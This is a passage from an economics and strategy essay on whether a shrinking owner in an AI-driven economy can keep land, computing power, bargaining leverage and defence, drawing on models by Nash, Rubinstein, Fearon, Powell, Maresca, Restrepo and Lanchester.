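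People who own land outright have been able to refuse high bids. *Farmer turns down $15.7 million offer from data center developers* (Ma, 2026) describes a farmer who rejected $60,000 an acre for 261 acres. GlobeSt (2026) reports that others have turned down as much as $80 million. These farmers are in the holder's position, and the high bids only gave them an option they did not want. But they can't stop the land around them from changing, and the farmer in Ma's article expects everything else nearby to be built on.

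Landowners also still have to buy energy. In January 2026, Virginia's regulator approved base-rate increases that add $11.24 a month to an average household's electricity bill. The property-industry publication Inman (2026) reports that the increases help pay for a larger grid, and that many people attribute much of the expansion to data centres. The state has since passed a law that shifts some of the cost to data centres. The regulator estimated that an earlier version of the law would have saved households about $5.52 a month. Water may also become more expensive, since many data centres need it for cooling. Eriksen (2026), in *Farming for data*, raises the question of water rights on the High Plains.

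This shows that AI-related businesses can outbid people for particular sites, but not that land in general is becoming unaffordable. Developers want places with power, water, network connections and permission to build, and for now such sites are much scarcer than land overall.

### Could the supply grow?

Some resources are less fixed than they look. Korinek and Stiglitz note that people use only about 0.1% of the energy that the Earth receives from the sun, so energy use could grow about a thousandfold before reaching that limit. If it rose in step with total wealth in the standard example, it would reach the limit in about year 42. Energy use would probably grow more slowly than wealth, so reaching the limit would take longer.

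B could also put its machines where few people want to live. Trammell and Patel suggest that new technology may let capital operate productively in international waters and in space. Each factory that moves offshore or into orbit leaves more land for A, regardless of who owns space. But B will move its machines only if the saving in rent exceeds the extra cost of operating there. That extra cost therefore limits how high rents can go, and A is safe from being priced out only if it can afford rent at that limit.

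### Taking land out of the auction

Governments can also stop rich bidders from competing for certain land. If zoning rules allow only homes on a plot, a data centre developer has no reason to bid for it, and its price depends on what residents can pay. According to the Atlanta Journal-Constitution, developers pay more for land that already has permission for data centres because it lets them avoid local opposition. This premium suggests that the rules keep them off other land.

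Residents still compete for land under zoning. If B wants a large estate on land reserved for homes, it can outbid A. A minimum allocation for each person, or a ban on selling reserved land to outsiders, would protect A more reliably than zoning.

The government can repeal any such rule. Data centre developers can promise local authorities a great deal of tax revenue, and GlobeSt reports that this can change how those authorities decide to use land. A council with a budget to balance might rezone a reserved site even if every resident still had a vote. Someone who owns land outright can refuse an offer without anyone's agreement, but a tenant on protected land depends on officials who may be receiving better offers from B.

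## Does an owner's share of computing power matter?

If demand for computing power doubles this month, buyers can only bid against each other for existing chips, as they do for land. Over several years, manufacturers can build more factories and make more chips, as they do with phones. So whether a falling share hurts A depends partly on how long A can wait, and partly on whether A needs its computers to outperform B's.

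### AI gets cheaper while chips get dearer

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends, estimated in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (2026) that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score has been falling about 13-fold a year. *The Price of Progress* (2025) puts the fall at five- to tenfold a year. The supply of hardware is also growing. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. Capacity to run AI agents, which depends on memory and connections as well as raw speed, grew 4.6-fold in a year.

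But demand has grown even faster, and in 2026 memory ran short. TechRadar's *Memory price skyrockets* reports that worldwide revenue from DRAM, the main type of computer memory, was 369% higher in the third quarter than a year earlier, while shipments rose only about 4%. The price of one standard chip rose from $8.70 in October 2025 to $48 by September 2026. AI capacity could still grow because manufacturers shifted their output from ordinary computers to data centres. Asianet Newsable reported in November 2026 that the International Energy Agency also lists chip packaging and grid connections among the limits on growth.

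Consumers were outbid for memory chips. The price of an older chip for everyday laptops reached $27.50 in October, its nineteenth monthly record in a row, according to Rojas (2026) in *A basic memory chip for everyday laptops hit $27.50 in October*. *AI keeps consumer prices high in ‘RAMaggedon’ chip crunch* (2026) reports that the price of 16 gigabytes of memory in a Hong Kong computer centre rose from HK$300–400 to HK$1,500. One shop manager there said that his business had halved, and that customers who could wait were waiting or settling for slower memory. Global shipments of personal computers fell by 20% in a year, according to Hale (2026) in *The RAMpocalypse has led global PC shipments to drop 20 percent*.

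People who rent computing power have also paid more. The cloud company Nebius raised its hourly rates for four Nvidia chips by 17–21% in October, according to *Nebius (NASDAQ: NBIS) Hikes AI Compute Prices By Up To 21%* (Scott, 2026). These on-demand rates apply to customers without a long-term contract.

AI can become cheaper to use even if chips become more expensive. If an hour on a chip costs 21% more but better software lets the chip do five times as much work, each unit of work costs about a quarter as much as before. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) estimates that the world's capacity to produce tokens, the word fragments that language models read and write, is growing 3.4-fold a year, while demand is growing about tenfold. It therefore expects the largest models to become more expensive to use and everyday users to move to smaller ones, which are improving fast enough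 to match today's best models soon.

Samsung's chief financial officer expects the shortage to deepen in 2027 and continue through 2028. While the shortage lasts, computing power is much like land, and A can lose out to B even if both are growing richer.

### Where a fixed amount is enough

When A asks an AI system about a rash, the answer is no less correct because B has a better system. The same is true of running a household or checking a contract for mistakes. A needs a certain amount of computing power for these uses, and that amount falls as AI becomes more efficient.

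Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson (2025), in *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth*, modelled this with two developers. One always spends $1,000 on training a model, while the other starts at $1,000 and multiplies its spending by about 3.6 each year. Both benefit from better chips and algorithms. Each further reduction in a model's prediction error takes more computation than the last, so the bigger spender's advantage first grows and then shrinks. It peaks after a little over three years with the paper's main figures, or after about ten with an older estimate of how error falls with computation.

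*Two AI Metrics Diverged* (Fogelson, Brown and colleagues, 2026) generalised the result. The gap between two developers usually persists when one's computing power grows exponentially faster, but it eventually disappears if the measure of performance has a ceiling, such as 100% accuracy. The paper compares two software engineers. One checks an AI agent's code every few hours and wants it to be right, so near-perfect accuracy is enough. The other wants the agent to take on the longest task it can manage, so will always prefer the larger model.

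Whether B's extra computing power matters can depend on whether we compare the models' error rates by difference or by ratio. On Fogelson and colleagues' figures, halving a model's errors takes about 90 times as much training computation. In year 50 B can buy 77.5 times as much as A, so B's model would make roughly half as many errors. If A's model misses a serious problem in one contract in 1,000, B's misses one in about 2,000. That difference hardly matters to someone signing a lease, but by ratio A never catches up, however accurate both models become.

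The supply of computing power may already be large enough for many everyday uses. Epoch AI estimates that at the end of 2025 the newest Nvidia chips alone could have given every person on Earth up to 7 million tokens a month from a good open model, if requests were short. If requests were very long, as they can be when agents write software, each person would have had only 150,000 tokens a month. Employees at Meta used about a million tokens each per day. An equal share would therefore cover a great many medical questions, but it would not let everyone run a team of coding agents.

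Small users also don't have to train a model. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) found that models anyone can download had trailed the best closed models by about four months since January, slightly more than in October 2025. The best downloadable models that run on a home graphics card were a year or less behind, according to Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025*. Running a model at home makes A less dependent on large suppliers, but it requires the kind of hardware that has just risen sharply in price.

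### Where the other side's amount counts

Board games provide the clearest evidence that a lead in computing power can decide a contest. *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games* (2021) tested AI players of the strategy game Hex and found that a player with twice its opponent's computing power won about two thirds of the time. The ratio contest function predicts this result at a decisiveness of 1, which would give A a 1.3% chance against B in year 50. The suggested explanation is that each player has a pool of strategies proportional in size to its computing power, and whoever picks the better strategy wins. *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law* (2024) describes similar results for Connect Four and Pentago.

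Hex is a game of pure skill, with no facts to dispute, no judge and no market price. Even in Hex, a lead in computing power must eventually stop helping, because perfect play exists. The evidence for practical contests is thinner and mostly suggests that a lead has smaller effects there.

**Trading.** The nearest evidence comes from experiments in which AI agents negotiated purchases. *The Automated but Risky Game* (2025) found that buyers with weaker models paid roughly 2% more than buyers whose model was as strong as the seller's. A could tolerate that loss on everyday purchases. Financial trading may be harsher, because the first trader to notice a wrong price can take the whole profit, but there seems to be no public measurement of how much extra computing power adds to trading profits. A can also avoid this competition by holding its investments and trading rarely.

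**Litigation.** There is no good measurement here either. A litigant with more computing power might find a better precedent, or a contradiction among a million documents. But the facts limit how strong a case can become, and a judge can read only so much, so the benefit of more computing power probably levels off in most disputes. It would level off later if courts allowed each side unlimited filings and used AI to read them.

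In the experiments on political persuasion, a 77.5-fold lead in training computation gave an advantage of about three percentage points, which matters in a close election.

**Software flaws.** Epoch AI found in October 2026 that the best downloadable model was six to seven months behind the best closed models in cyber capabilities. That gap could be enough for an attacker to find a flaw before the defender does. Polls by Epoch AI and Ipsos found no detectable rise between June and September in the share of US adults who had experienced a cyber incident, but these polls do not measure what a determined, rich attacker could do to one chosen victim.

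In a research race, as in the patent race described earlier, each side's chance of finding an idea first may simply equal its share of the experiments. AI developers behave as though computing power matters a great deal. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. However, a developer can lead without most of the world's chips. OpenAI used only about 10–15% of global AI computing power at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute*. Downloadable models also lag the leading models by only four months, which suggests that followers soon acquire much of what the winners discover.

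### Would AI labour go to whoever is richest?

In *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations* (2025), the economist Caleb Maresca models what might happen if relative wealth determined who controls AI workers. In the model, AI replaces all human labour on an uncertain date. The total amount of labour stays the same, but the wages go to whoever controls the AI workers. Each household receives a permanent allotment of these workers according to its wealth on that date.

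The allotments follow the ratio contest function, with wealth in place of spending and a parameter *λ* (lambda) in place of decisiveness. At *λ* = 0 everyone gets the same amount of AI labour. At *λ* = 1 AI labour is proportional to wealth, and at higher values the rich get more than a proportional share.

Knowing this, every household wants to be richer than the others when the date comes. Maresca assumes that all households start identical, so they all save more and nobody gets ahead. They consume less and end up with the same allotments they would have had anyway. Saving starts at about 80% of output, which Maresca admits is extreme.

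Interest rates rise as well. Only capital counts towards the allotment, so a household that lends money instead of holding capital gives up part of its claim on future AI labour and demands a higher rate in return. The table gives Maresca's interest rates for a one-year loan at the start of the race under two forecasts of the date, one from the AI forecaster Ajeya Cotra and an earlier one from the prediction platform Metaculus. The last column applies the function to the standard example, assuming the allotment happens in year 10.

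| *λ* | Interest rate, Cotra's forecast | Interest rate, Metaculus forecast | A's part of AI labour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.05% | 3.07% | 50% |
| 1 | 9.85% | 16.34% | 29.5% |
| 2 | 10.50% | 17.70% | 15% |
| 4 | 10.87% | 18.51% | 3% |

Most of the rise in interest rates comes from allocating labour by wealth at all. But *λ* matters a great deal to a household that has fallen behind. Maresca's households are identical, so this never happens to them. A would keep its reduced share permanently, even if it later began to save as much as B.

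Maresca does not specify how the allotment happens and says it could work through markets or politics. An ordinary market would work differently. Suppose an AI worker earns 10 units a year and other investments return 20%. Nobody will pay more than 50 units for the worker. At that price, A and B both earn 20% on their money. B can buy more workers because it has more money, but neither owner gets a worker for less than it is worth. The gain goes to whoever owned the AI companies and chips before their price rose. A could have had some of that gain by investing early, whatever its share of total wealth.

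An auction would produce Maresca's *λ* = 1 only if AI workers were the only thing owners could buy. A would then have 29.5% of the money in the auction and get 29.5% of the workers. Even that result would not last if people could make more AI workers. Latecomers could then buy workers for what they cost to produce, and most of the reason to race would disappear. Maresca mentions that people might make more AI workers but leaves this possibility to later research.

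Sellers don't always sell to the highest bidder, though. TechRadar describes memory buyers scrambling to secure an allocation instead of haggling, and Epoch AI notes that Anthropic has cut its customers' usage limits at peak hours. According to Epoch AI, five companies held about 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. When a few suppliers have to choose whom to serve, they may favour their largest customers, and B could then get computing power that A can't buy. Maresca's assumption is therefore plausible during a shortage, or if governments hand out AI labour under pressure from the rich, but it is a poor description of a market in which supply can grow.

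### What a fixed stock would earn

Suppose A bought some computing power and never added to it. In *We Won't be Missed*, the economist Pascual Restrepo (2025) shows why A's income need not fall as B builds more. He assumes that AI can eventually do all the work that growth depends on. While people are still needed for some of that work, a shortage of workers limits how much extra computers can add. Once people are no longer needed for it, doubling the computing power doubles every essential input, and so doubles output. Each unit of computing power then adds the same amount to output, however many units there are.

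In a competitive market, each unit of computing power earns what it adds to output. A's income from its fixed stock therefore stays constant while its share of total income falls towards zero. The standard example also assumes this, since returns stay at 20% even after B's wealth has grown 9,100-fold.

If AI also does scientific research, the same stock of computing power earns more over time. More computing power leads to more discoveries, and in Restrepo's model these make every computer more productive, including A's. The size of the gain depends on how quickly ideas become harder to find. The table assumes that technology improves with the square root of total computing power, and that A owns 10 units that each earn 1 at the start.

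| Total computing power | A's share | A's income without AI research | A's income with AI research |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10% | 10 | 10 |
| 1,000 | 1% | 10 | 32 |
| 10,000 | 0.1% | 10 | 100 |

In the last column, A becomes ten times richer entirely because others have invested. Restrepo suggests that a society could treat computing power as a public resource, like land, and distribute the income from it. On these figures, even a small fixed claim could support someone indefinitely.

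The result depends on B's discoveries reaching A's computers. If B kept them secret, A would be back in the third column. A would also have to reinvest enough to replace its chips as they wore out. Restrepo finds that if computing power is the bottleneck during the transition, the value of each unit falls until it reaches its long-run level, so today's owners can't count on the high prices of a shortage lasting.

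A constant income would still fall behind rising rents. Restrepo's model leaves this problem out because it includes no land and treats energy as part of computing power, which grows without bound.

### How far behind can A afford to be?

Falling costs help both A and B. Suppose AI of a given quality becomes 13 times cheaper every year, and each owner spends in proportion to its wealth. A will be able to afford the AI that B has in year 50 about 20 months later, but by then B will be able to afford better AI. If AI becomes only five times cheaper every year, the delay is about 32 months. B's lead in wealth doubles every eight years, and each doubling adds only three to five months to the delay.

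For medical advice or contracts, being two or three years behind is a minor nuisance, and it stops mattering once A's system is good enough. In a race for a patent, the same delay could mean losing almost every time. A would do better if it could buy B's latest models, since B's only advantage would then be running more copies. In a contest like Hex, though, that might be enough for B to win.

The delay is short only because progress is fast. If algorithms stopped improving and chips improved 1.4-fold a year, as Gundlach and colleagues assume, A would be about 13 years behind B. The delay would be harmless if progress had slowed because AI was already close to the best possible at everything A needed. But if progress had slowed for lack of new ideas, A might spend those 13 years with an AI doctor, lawyer and investment manager that were all plainly worse than B's.

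## What bargaining leverage does a shrinking owner keep?

Sometimes B needs A's consent to get what it wants, so it cannot win by outspending A as it might in a contest. For example, B may want to run a power line across A's land or combine A's patents with its own. The price A can charge for its consent depends on what each side gets if the talks fail, how long each can wait, and how much each fears failure.

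### What each side can afford to lose

In 1950 the mathematician John Nash proposed a rule for how two sides will divide a gain. Under this rule, they choose the division that maximizes the product of their gains in utility, each measured relative to having no deal. Nash showed that no other rule meets four conditions: it wastes nothing, it treats identical sides identically, it doesn't depend on the units of utility, and its result doesn't change if divisions the sides would not have chosen are removed.

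Suppose A and B can produce 1,000 units if they agree and nothing if they don't, and each keeps its existing wealth either way. Suppose also that each values its total wealth logarithmically, so that a doubling is worth the same to a poor owner as to a rich one. If A has *a* units, B has *b*, and A receives *x* of the 1,000, Nash's rule selects the *x* that maximises

ln((*a* + *x*)/*a*) × ln((*b* + 1,000 − *x*)/*b*).

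If A has 50 units and B has 3,876, A gets about 319. In year 50, when A has 5,870 and B has 455,022, A gets about 490. B is 77.5 times as rich as A in both cases, so the whole improvement comes from absolute wealth.

To see why, suppose the two sides are considering an even split, and either can demand one more unit at some risk of losing the deal. In the poorer pair, the deal would multiply A's wealth by eleven, so A would accept at most a 0.08% risk of losing it. B's wealth would rise by only 13%, so B would accept a 0.19% risk. A therefore gives way until both would accept the same risk, which happens when A's share has fallen to 319 units. In the richer pair, A would accept a 0.19% risk at an even split and B a 0.20% risk. A is rich enough to do without the 500 units, so it hardly needs to give way.

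This advantage depends on the prize staying small compared with A's wealth. If both fortunes and the prize were 117 times larger, A would get 31.9% of the prize, the same share it got when it was poor. The table applies Nash's rule to the standard example, first with a fixed prize and then with one that grows with the economy.

| Years elapsed | A's share of wealth | A's part of a fixed 1,000 units | A's part of a prize equal to a quarter of all wealth |
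|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 10 | 29.5% | 45% | 48% |
| 25 | 10.2% | 44% | 43% |
| 50 | 1.3% | 49% | 32% |

Even in the last column, A's part falls much more slowly than its share of wealth, because B gets nothing from the deal without A's consent.

### Delay and going elsewhere

Nash's rule leaves out the haggling. In 1982 the economist Ariel Rubinstein modelled it as two sides taking turns making offers, with delay making the prize less valuable to them. According to *War as a Commitment Problem* (Powell 2006), fully informed bargainers in this model have only one reasonable course, and they agree on the first offer. The more patient side gets more because it loses less by refusing an offer. Suppose the sides make one offer a year, and a unit received next year is worth 0.90 units today to A and 0.95 to B. A gets 34% of the prize if it makes the first offer and 31% if B does.

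If both owners can borrow and invest freely at 20%, a unit of money received next year is worth 1/1.2 units today to either of them, however they feel about waiting. B seems more patient than A, since it has reinvested everything for fifty years, but A's impatience hurts it mainly when it can't borrow against the deal or when they are bargaining over something other than money, such as a say in how a city develops. Absolute wealth also helps A, because an owner with nearly 590 units a year to spend doesn't need a quick settlement to cover its expenses.

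A side may also be able to leave and deal with somebody else. In a model like Rubinstein's, this option affects the deal only if it is worth more than what the side would get by staying. If A can expect 490 units from B, another buyer's offer of 300 changes nothing, because B knows that A would not take it. If the other buyer offered 600, B would have to match it to keep A.

B also has outside options. If it can route its power line around A's land for 200 units, A cannot charge more than 200, however rich A is. Better technology will often make such detours cheaper. A is in a stronger position if several large owners compete for its consent.

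### When the stronger side can take what it wants

Piccione and Rubinstein (2007), in *Equilibrium in the Jungle*, drop the assumption used so far that each owner keeps its wealth if talks fail. They rank people by strength and let a stronger person take anything from a weaker one without a fight and without using up any resources. The strongest person gets the bundle of goods they like best, the next strongest chooses from what remains, and so on down the ranking.

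Only rank matters in this model, as with an ordinal positional good. If strength follows wealth, B can take what it likes from A after one year, and its later 77-fold lead gives it no further power over A. What A keeps depends on how much B wants. Piccione and Rubinstein assume that each person can consume only a limited amount, and say that otherwise the strongest would get everything. They defend this limit as a physical fact about consumption but accept, as Pagano does, that the desire for wealth may have no limit. B has shown no sign of a limit to its desire for wealth.

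Real societies protect some possessions better than others. *Equilibrium in the Jungle Edgeworth Box* (Houba and Luttens, 2025) models two people who bargain after the stronger has seized some of what the law fails to protect. In its example, the weaker person starts with everything, 4 units of each of two goods. If the weaker person has all the bargaining power, the stronger one seizes the bundle he or she likes best, 2 units of the first good and 2.67 of the second. The two then trade, and the stronger person ends up with about 2.3 units of each good.

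If the stronger person has all the bargaining power, it seizes all four units of the second good and only one of the first. It likes this bundle less, but the weaker person is now desperate for the second good and gives up much of the first to get some back. The stronger person ends up with 3.25 units of each. A therefore has most to fear from B seizing something A can't do without, even if B has no use for it. Secure title to a water supply may strengthen A's bargaining position more than secure title to a much more valuable seafront.

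### Promises from a side that is growing stronger

Taking things by force usually causes losses, and the prospect of those losses gives even a weak owner something to bargain with. Suppose A and B could fight over everything in year 50, A's chance of winning equals its share of wealth, and fighting would destroy a fifth of the total. On average, fighting would leave A with 1% of the original total and B with 79%. A peaceful deal saves the other 20%. If they divided the saving equally, A would get 11%. In Powell's simplest model, however, one side makes a single offer and keeps the entire saving. If B made that offer, A would get 1%.

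In *Rationalist Explanations for War*, the political scientist James Fearon asks why wars happen when some peaceful deal is always better than fighting. One answer is that the side gaining strength can't bind itself to honour today's terms. Both sides know it can demand better terms once it is stronger, so the declining side may fight while it still has a chance. It may do so even if it doesn't expect to be attacked later, to avoid the peace it would then have to accept.

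Powell gives a condition for this. Fighting breaks out if the shift in power from one period to the next is larger than the bargaining surplus, meaning what there is to divide minus what the two sides could secure by fighting. For very patient sides the condition becomes

Δ(1 − *d*) > *d*,

where *d* is the fraction that fighting destroys and Δ is the fall in the declining side's chance of winning. If fighting destroys a fifth of the total, the chance must fall by more than 25 percentage points.

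A's decline is much slower than that. If its chance of winning equals its share, that chance falls by at most 2.2 percentage points a year, and A would fight over one year's fall only if fighting destroyed less than about 2% of the total. But Krainin (2015) shows that slow shifts that persist can also cause preventive war, sometimes after a delay. Suppose A cares as much about the distant future as about today and considers its whole fall from 50% to 1.3%. By the same formula, A would then gain by fighting in year 0 if fighting destroyed less than about a third of the total.

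These models divide a prize of fixed size, so they leave out the growth in A's own wealth that fighting would put at risk. An owner is tempted to fight only if it wants a large share for its own sake or expects B to take its wealth later.

A more likely danger for A is a series of small concessions. Fearon (1996), in *Bargaining Over Objects that Influence Future Bargaining Power*, studies two states dividing territory that makes its holder stronger. Each demand is the most the other side will accept. If small transfers change the odds of winning a war only slightly, no war occurs, but the weaker state may still disappear.

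Whether a shrinking owner keeps its leverage depends on how decisive fighting is. Suppose the weaker side holds 30% of the territory, and leave aside the losses from war. Under the ratio contest function with a decisiveness of 2, its chance of winning is 15.5%. It would rather give up some land than fight, but when its holding falls to 20%, its chance falls to 6%, so it gives up more. At a decisiveness of 0.5, its chance is 40%, which is more than it holds, so the other side makes concessions until the division is roughly equal. A shrinking owner that can't tell which case it is in should be most reluctant to give up assets that would strengthen the other side in the next round of talks.

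Finland faced this choice in 1939, when the Soviet Union demanded some tiny islands in the Gulf of Finland. Fearon explains that the Finns refused largely because they didn't trust Stalin not to use the islands to press for more, and war followed. The islands may have been worth little in themselves, but gaining a strategic island or a mountain pass can abruptly change the odds of winning a war. Powell shows that a series of small concessions can then fail to keep the peace.

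### When to settle early

When the law protects what both sides own and the prize is fixed, A loses little by waiting, because its part of the 1,000 units never falls below about 435 and later recovers. A has more reason to settle early over anything B will eventually be strong enough to take. But B's promise alone gives A little protection, so an early settlement should give A something at once that B can't easily take back.

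Fearon suggests that a rising state can avoid an attack by handing over some of the sources of its new strength. In *Bargaining over power*, Chadefaux (2011) gives demilitarised zones and abandoned weapons programmes as examples of states limiting their own future power. The equivalent between owners could be a stake in the faster-growing fortune. A tenth of B's wealth costs 5 units in year 0. If A left that stake untouched, it would be worth 45,500 units in year 50, nearly eight times A's other wealth. A could get the same result without B by putting 5 of its own units into a trust that reinvested everything. Either way, A keeps the gain only if B cannot seize the asset later.

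B has a selfish reason to settle while nobody knows who will fall behind. Forethought's *Should we make grand deals about post-AGI outcomes?* compares such early deals to lightning insurance, which a homeowner can buy only before the house burns down. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do roughly any intellectual work a person can.) Suppose one of two owners will end up with 98.7% of all wealth and the other with 1.3%, and each values its share logarithmically.

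If the two owners are equally likely to win, each would accept any guaranteed share above 11% instead of gambling, so they can agree on any split between 11% and 89%. If one becomes 90% likely to win, it will insist on at least 64%, while the other would accept as little as 2%. Once the result is certain, the winner has no reason to make a deal. In the standard example, A's decline is certain once both owners have chosen how much to save, so A needs to reach such an agreement before then.

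Forethought also warns that people could sign away enormous resources in early deals before they understand the consequences, and be unable to earn them back by working. It suggests limiting how much anyone may stake and creating ways to void deals that were clearly misguided from the start. A reader adds that powerful parties have often broken earlier agreements once they could.

### Leverage that wealth does not buy

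People without much wealth can still bargain if others need their work. A strike works because production stops. If 1,000 units of output require both A's workers and B's machines, and both sides value each unit equally, Nash's rule gives A half, even if A owns nothing else. But if B can replace the workers with robots for 200 units, A can't get more than 200, and that limit falls as robots become cheaper.

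Trammell and Patel think it is hopeless to preserve this leverage by steering technology so that production always depends on human labour. Some owners could remain necessary in other ways, such as by holding a patent with no substitute or the only site where a cable can land. That leverage comes from one particular asset, so it can survive a fall in the owner's share. It lasts until B finds an alternative or can take the asset.

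Trammell and Patel suggest that the ability to destroy can also be a form of real power. AI might let many people do great damage, for example by engineering a virus, even when nobody needs them as workers. Trammell and Patel don't recommend blackmail, but they hope that a much milder capacity for harm could be shared widely enough for people to demand a say in laws and in how society uses its resources. In Nash's terms, such a capacity strengthens A by making failed talks worse for B.

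In a reply to the essay, a co-author of *Gradual Disempowerment* raises two objections. First, biological weapons mostly endanger people, so they threaten a state less as more of it runs on machines. A virus that kills A's neighbours would not damage a data centre in orbit. Second, if the threat did work, the state would see a large, free human population as a liability and want to reduce or confine it.

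The threat is also hard to believe, because carrying it out after talks fail would bring A no benefit and could destroy A's own fortune. B may therefore ignore it. Sharing the capacity widely adds another danger, because any one holder might use it. If a million people each had a one-in-a-million chance of using it in a given year, there would be a 63% chance that at least one did. Nobody has described a capacity that is strong enough to influence B, safe enough to share widely and hard for B to remove. Votes and secure property give A leverage with much less danger, but someone has to enforce both.

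### Can machines enforce the bargain?

If B could give up the ability to break its word, much of the commitment problem would disappear. The essay *Freeing Thucydides* proposes that AI could let rival states do this. Within a country, people trust contracts because the state punishes those who break them, but rival powers have never had an enforcer they all trusted. An AI controlling weapons might come with strong guarantees that it would follow agreed rules indefinitely. The essay points out that American states accepted something similar when they gave a federal government control of armed force.

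The assumption that every AI serves its owner faithfully makes this harder, because B's AI will help B escape a promise B regrets. The enforcer therefore has to be faithful to the agreement instead, and A has to be able to check that it is. *Freeing Thucydides* acknowledges that inspecting a model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, doesn't by itself show how it will act. The essay suggests that the two sides could jointly train the enforcer or hold its weights in joint custody, and that imperfect verification may be enough if the alternative is much worse.

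*Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) considers how a country far ahead in AI might bind itself not to trample others. One proposal is to write respect for other countries' sovereignty into the rules its AI systems are trained to follow. But such training sometimes fails, and showing another country that the systems follow these rules raises unsolved technical problems.

Simple contracts are easier to automate. *Smart contracts* are programs that carry out an agreement when certain conditions hold, and they could pay A a percentage of B's recorded income each year. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025) cautions that they need a reliable digital connection to the facts they depend on. If B hides income or moves it into a new company, the program may pay A nothing. LawAI's *Treaty-Following AI* lists similar hurdles for treaties, including loopholes that AI agents might exploit and the difficulty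 of enforcing promises to share AI's benefits for their full term.

Reliable commitment could also hurt A. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) warns that AI systems able to make binding commitments could enable extortion and brinkmanship. Suppose B irreversibly instructs a machine to reject any division of the 1,000 units that gives A more than 10. If A learns of this before committing itself, its best reply is to accept 10 units, although Nash's rule would have given it 490. If A and B make incompatible commitments before either learns of the other's, both get nothing. A therefore needs its own means of commitment, or a law against such ultimatums, as well as a way to hold B to its promises.

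AI might make agreements easier to monitor and enforce, though Trammell and Patel call this a tenuous hope. Even if it does, the technology may come too late to help A. *Freeing Thucydides* observes that a permanent settlement would reflect the distribution of military power when the parties made it. If that power follows wealth, the two owners would settle as equals in year 0. By year 25 A would have about a tenth of the power, and by year 50 little more than a hundredth.

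## Can a fixed amount of defence protect a small owner?

An owner that can't hold a rival to its promises may try to make itself too hard to attack. By year 50, A has 5,870 units of wealth and can buy far more protection than it could at the start, but B has 77.5 times as much to spend on an attack. If some fixed amount of protection stops an attacker of any size, A will eventually be rich enough to buy it. But if A's protection has to grow as fast as B's spending, A becomes less safe every year.

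### The price of overcoming a defence

In the study of war, the offence-defence balance is the relative ease of attacking and defending. In *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*, Robert Jervis (1978) asks whether a state must spend more or less than a dollar to offset each dollar its rival spends on forces that could attack it. He treats the advantage of striking first as a separate matter, which mainly affects whether a crisis turns into a war. He writes that if defence is much cheaper than attack, a state can be content with much smaller forces than its rival's, and weak states can hold off strong ones or make conquest not worth attempting. But his further claim, that this advantage makes aggression almost impossible, applies to states of roughly equal size.

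Glaser and Kaufmann, in *What Is the Offense-Defense Balance and How Can We Measure It?*, define the balance as the cost of the forces an attacker needs to take territory, divided by the cost of the defender's forces. Suppose the ratio is always 3:1, and A and B put the same fraction of their wealth into forces. A can then hold B off until B is three times as rich as A, which happens in about year 13. A ratio of 10:1 would protect A until about year 26, and 100:1 until about year 53. Each tenfold increase in the ratio gives A about 26 more years.

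Glaser and Kaufmann were answering critics who said that the balance had no agreed definition and that nobody could measure it. Blagden (2021), in *When Does Competition Become Conflict?*, still asks whether a meaningful balance exists. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) points out that people use the term for the temptation to attack, the damage attacks do, and the difficulty of carrying them out. It doubts that asking which side has the advantage is very useful, since policy aims to help defenders either way. But A needs to know whether the ratio stays the same as both sides spend more.

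### How much better must A's forces be?

Lanchester's equations, which he proposed during the First World War, describe how two forces wear each other down. Niall MacKay (2005), in *Lanchester combat models*, derives the two main results. Let *A* and *B* be the sizes of the two owners' forces, and let *a* and *b* be the number of enemy fighters that each of their own fighters destroys per minute. If everyone can aim at everyone else, then

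d*A*/d*t* = −*bB* and d*B*/d*t* = −*aA*.

It follows that *aA*² − *bB*² stays constant throughout the battle, so A wins only if *aA*² is larger than *bB*² at the start. This is the square law. Numbers are squared because a larger force inflicts more damage and also spreads the damage it suffers among more fighters.

The linear law applies to hand-to-hand fighting, where each fighter faces one opponent at a time, and to random fire into an area, where a larger force also presents more targets. Under this law, A wins if *aA* is larger than *bB*.

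The table shows how many times more effective A's fighters would have to be if both owners put the same fraction of their wealth into forces. The last column uses an exponent of 0.7, which follows from an analysis of many battles that MacKay cites.

| Years elapsed | Linear law | Square law | Exponent of 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.4 | 5.7 | 1.8 |
| 25 | 8.8 | 77.5 | 4.6 |
| 50 | 77.5 | About 6,000 | 21 |

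A can avoid the square law if it holds a position, such as a narrow mountain pass, that makes B's forces arrive in small groups. In one of MacKay's examples, a force has half as many fighters as its enemy, but each is three times as effective. It loses an open battle, because two squared is more than three. If it can fight the enemy one half at a time, it wins with nearly 60% of its own fighters left. If A could make B's forces arrive in 77 or 78 groups, each about the size of A's own force, the effectiveness it needed in year 50 would fall from about 6,000 times B's to 77.5 times. A is unlikely to get that advantage from better machines, since its AI would probably be two or three years behind B's.

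The laws are a rough guide at best. MacKay reports that the best-fitting exponents vary greatly between battles, so the equations are of little use for predicting any particular battle. *The Wiener Path Integral Interpretation of the 3:1 Combat Rule* (2025) attributes the poor fit to the large role of chance in combat.

Whatever the exponent, the winner of a Lanchester battle depends only on the ratio between the two forces and on their effectiveness. Multiplying both forces by a thousand does not change the winner, so no fixed amount of defence makes A safe.

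### Filling the gaps in a wall

*How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?* (Ben Garfinkel and Allan Dafoe, 2019) shows how a fixed amount of defence can be enough. If a wall covers half of a border, an attacker can walk around it. Doubling the wall's length closes the border, so the second half adds much more protection than the first. The paper's example is France's Maginot Line, which did not extend along the Belgian border, apparently in part because of the cost. Germany went around it in 1940. If both sides had had twice the resources, France might have fared better.

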